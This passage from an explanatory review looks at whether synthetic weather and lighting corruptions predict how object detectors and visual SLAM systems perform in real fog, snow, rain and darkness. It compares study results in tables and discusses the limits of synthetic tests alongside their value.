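A synthetic corruption evidently doesn't have to look realistic to rank networks correctly. Synthetic snow predicts results in real snow well, even though people can easily see the difference. Synthetic fog is a poor predictor of results in real fog, possibly because the standard program fades near and distant objects equally. The frost corruption, which overlays a picture of ice on the photo, predicts scores in real fog better than synthetic fog does.

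Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that the average score over all synthetic corruptions is a reliable proxy for comparing networks in real weather. However, a strong network tends to do well on everything, which alone produces a positive correlation between synthetic and real results. A corruption benchmark is therefore worth running only if it predicts how detectors rank in real weather better than their clean scores do.

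In the aerial study, it didn't. Arsenos and colleagues tested their eight aircraft detectors on 10,641 images from real flights with two drones, in conditions that included cloud, light rain and intense light. These are the AP scores on those flights, with each detector's rank on all three tests:

| Detector | AP, real flights | Rank, real flights | Rank, clean | Rank, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
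| CenterNet2 | 38.9 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| YOLOv5 | 37.3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| DETR | 33.4 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| YOLOX | 32.7 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Faster R-CNN | 29.0 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| DiffusionDet | 28.5 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| YOLOv8 | 24.8 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| RetinaNet | 14.2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Arsenos and colleagues see a close relationship between robustness to corruptions and performance in flight, except for CenterNet2. But DETR and YOLOv8 each rank four places differently in flight than on the corrupted images. The rank correlation with the flight results is 0.71 for clean AP and only 0.43 for corrupted AP. With eight detectors, that difference could be due to chance, but the corrupted scores didn't predict the flight results better than the clean scores did. The flights also involved different cameras and surroundings, so they tested more than resistance to bad weather.

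The ranking of training methods can change as well. In Ofori-Oduro and Amer's experiment, MixUp barely helped YOLOv4 on the 15 standard corruptions. Mao and colleagues found that MixUp mattered more on COCO-O than any other augmentation used for the detector YOLOX-S. Removing it lowered AP from 19.8 to 17.7. Those scores are averages that include COCO-O's artworks, so they don't show what MixUp does in real weather.

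### Evidence from camera tracking

*Failure or Drift?* (Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper, 2026) examines how the choice of simulation affects the ranking of two learned visual SLAM systems, DPVO and DROID-SLAM. Visual SLAM (simultaneous localization and mapping) software works out a camera's path from its video while building a map of the surroundings. The researchers made 115 corrupted versions of a single drive from KITTI and compared the systems by how many metres their estimated paths deviated from the true one.

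With simple image corruptions such as noise, blur and brightness changes, DPVO was more accurate than DROID-SLAM in 30 of 43 comparisons. With corruptions designed to respect the scene's geometry, including fog and rain, DROID-SLAM was more accurate in all 33. These results don't contradict each other, because the two groups contain mostly different effects. But someone who ran only the simple tests could have chosen the less accurate system for use on rainy roads.

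The researchers then compared three simulated conditions with real drives:

| Simulated condition | More accurate in simulation | Real drive | More accurate in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain and contrast change | DROID-SLAM, by 17.96 m | rainy afternoon | DROID-SLAM, by 16.40 m |
| Fog and contrast change | DROID-SLAM, by 2.27 m | winter morning | DROID-SLAM, by 5.15 m |
| Brightness and contrast change | DROID-SLAM, by 5.51 m | cloudy evening | DPVO, by 10.85 m |

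The structured rain and fog simulations correctly predicted which system would do better on the real drives, but the simple lighting change did not. Thomas and colleagues say this is because changing brightness and contrast leaves out headlights, automatic exposure, uneven lighting and the camera's own noise. That is plausible, but three drives are very little evidence. DROID-SLAM did better in every simulation, so always predicting DROID-SLAM would also have been right twice. The real drives followed different routes, and which system did better varied by route even on clean video. The close match of 17.96 and 16.40 m is probably a coincidence, since the researchers warn that errors on different routes aren't comparable.

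### Training on simulated conditions

The largest gain on real images comes from Premakumara and colleagues. They retrained four detectors on COCO after darkening 20%, 50% or 70% of the training photos, then tested them on the real dark photos in ExDark:

| Share darkened | DETR-ResNet-101 | DETR-ResNet-50 | YOLOv4 | YOLOv4-tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 51.85 | 48.28 | 49.48 | 32.45 |
| 20% | 61.43 | 58.59 | 60.45 | 38.58 |
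| 50% | 70.56 | 62.58 | 61.57 | 42.59 |
| 70% | 76.47 | 66.89 | 62.45 | 56.73 |

DETR-ResNet-101 gained almost 25 points in the dark. Its score on ordinary COCO photos also rose, from 73.56 to 77.92, even though most of its training photos were now dark. The extra training may therefore have improved the detector in general. The 0% row doesn't rule this out, because the detectors in that row apparently had no extra training: their COCO scores are identical to those of the original detectors. But a general improvement of about 4 points can't easily explain a gain of 25 in the dark. The retraining experiment varied only brightness, so it provides no evidence about snow, fog or noise.

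Vinaykumar and Kamasani got a very different result with drone photos. They fine-tuned YOLOv11 on images together with copies darkened at only the two milder low-light settings. Recall at the strongest setting rose from 0 to 0.188, but on the real night photos the detector found only 4 of 759 people, up from 2.

The two results may be compatible. The detectors tested on ExDark scored between 32 and 52 before retraining, so many of the objects must have been visible enough to detect, while the drone detector started close to zero. If the unfamiliar city scenes were the main obstacle, training on darkness would not have removed it.

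In the aerial study, Arsenos and colleagues fine-tuned all eight detectors on their synthetic corruptions, and every one improved on the real flights. The average gain was 4.8 points, ranging from 0.8 for DiffusionDet to 11.3 for YOLOv5, which rose from 37.3 to 48.6. AP on the original clean test images fell by 0.9 points on average. The training set mixed fog, rain and low light with sensor noise, reduced colour depth and defocus, so the experiment can't show whether the simulated weather contributed to the gains.

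### Computed overlays and AI-generated photos

Rothmeier, Huber and Knoll separated weather from other corruptions in *Time to Shine*. They fine-tuned four COCO detectors to find cars, using 1,024 images each time. Half of these were always clear photos. The other half were more clear photos, clear photos with a computed weather overlay, or their Midjourney scenes of bad weather. The table gives AP on a scale of 0 to 100:

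| Test and detector | COCO detector | Clear photos | Computed overlay | Generated scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, Faster R-CNN | 50.0 | 49.2 | 51.3 | 53.2 |
| Fog, FCOS | 44.8 | 41.0 | 41.4 | 42.1 |
| Fog, RetinaNet | 45.0 | 38.3 | 39.9 | 41.0 |
| Fog, SSD | 21.8 | 22.4 | 23.5 | 23.7 |
| Snow, Faster R-CNN | 51.9 | 53.7 | 53.8 | 56.1 |
| Snow, FCOS | 46.2 | 41.9 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| Snow, RetinaNet | 45.6 | 39.6 | 40.1 | 41.9 |
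| Snow, SSD | 23.9 | 24.8 | 24.5 | 25.8 |

Fine-tuning on fog overlays raised scores in fog by an average of 1.3 points over fine-tuning on clear photos, and generated fog scenes raised them by 2.3. In snow, snowflake overlays added 0.1 points and generated snow scenes added about 1.5. In rain, overlays of rain streaks added 0.1 points, streaks combined with raindrops added 0.3, and generated rain scenes made almost no difference. Raindrops alone lowered the average by 2.7 points, but only because FCOS fell by 11.9. FCOS also lost 10 points on clear photos, so that training run probably went wrong. The fog scores include Foggy Cityscapes, whose fog is also synthetic, so part of the overlay's small gain may come from recognising cars in synthetic fog rather than real fog.

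The comparison isn't quite fair to overlays. The program added them to photos in only half of the training set, with a probability of 25%. About an eighth of the training images therefore had simulated weather, compared with half when the generator supplied the images. The researchers also tried overlay probabilities of up to 100% and saw little effect, but they added those overlays to scenes that already showed generated bad weather.

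Training on generated scenes of one kind of weather can also improve detection in another. Fine-tuning Faster R-CNN on generated fog raised its AP in snow from 53.7 to 55.5, while generated rain raised it to 55.6 and generated snow to 56.1. Most of the improvement in snow may therefore come from the variety of new scenes rather than the snow itself. Matching the weather mattered more in fog, where AP was 53.2 after training on generated fog and at most 50.3 after training on generated snow or rain.

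FCOS and RetinaNet did better in fog and snow before fine-tuning than after it. Rothmeier and colleagues consider this comparison unfair because COCO is much larger than their dataset. But it matters to a developer who already has a COCO detector, because the fine-tuned detectors all started from COCO weights. For these two, fine-tuning reduced performance by more than the simulated weather improved it.

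Larger and more realistic simulations haven't removed the problem. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, added fog to 270,000 driving photos. People preferred this fog to that of an established method in 93% of 440 comparisons. The researchers then trained detectors on the synthetic fog and fine-tuned them on real fog. With the default learning rate, these detectors performed worse than detectors trained on real fog alone. With a learning rate ten times as high, they performed better, but by at most 1.2 AP points. The higher rate presumably helped the detectors unlearn patterns specific to the simulation.

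Stylized training uses no simulated weather, but its gains on synthetic corruptions can carry over to real conditions. On BDD100K, it raised Faster R-CNN's AP from 23.6 to 24.2 in real snow and from 21.5 to 22.5 at night. These gains closed 14% and 12% of the gap, compared with 12% to 24% on the three synthetic benchmarks. They are small enough that confirming them would require repeated training runs.

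### Why researchers still need synthetic tests

Images of real bad weather are hard to collect. *Time to Shine* cites a project that recorded 1.4 million frames, of which 2.3% showed fog and 1.6% rain. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that Foggy Driving, a standard real-fog test set, has only 101 images. In a set that small, a few difficult cars can noticeably change the score. Simulation can produce thousands of foggy images from any labelled collection without new annotation.

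Synthetic corruption also lets researchers change the simulated weather while keeping the rest of the scene the same. In real recordings, the route, the traffic and the camera's exposure change along with the weather. Each corrupted image has a clean version, so if a detector finds a cyclist in the clean image but misses the cyclist in the corrupted one, the simulated weather is the cause.

Repeatability matters most when developers compare versions of the same detector. Vinaykumar and Kamasani calculate the random seed from the image's name, the corruption and the severity, so anyone with the original photos can recreate identical test images. A new version that suddenly misses people in simulated smoke has a real defect, even if nobody knows how often it will encounter such smoke. Synthetic tests are therefore good at finding weaknesses, which developers can then check on a smaller set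 of real images. *FogDrive* (2026), which presents a synthetic driving dataset with graded fog, likewise advises validating any result on real measurements before applying it to real fog.

ACDC would allow a more direct comparison of simulated and real fog, because its bad-weather photos come with clear photos of the same places. Researchers could score a detector on the clear photos, the real foggy photos, and the clear photos with simulated fog of the same visibility added. To make the labels comparable, they would have to leave out objects that are unrecognisable in either fog. If the detector lost 10 points in real fog and 15 in simulated fog, the simulation would be too harsh by about 5 points, apart from differences in traffic. Repeating the test with a few dozen detectors would also show whether scores in simulated fog predict the detectors' ranking in real fog better than clean scores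 do.
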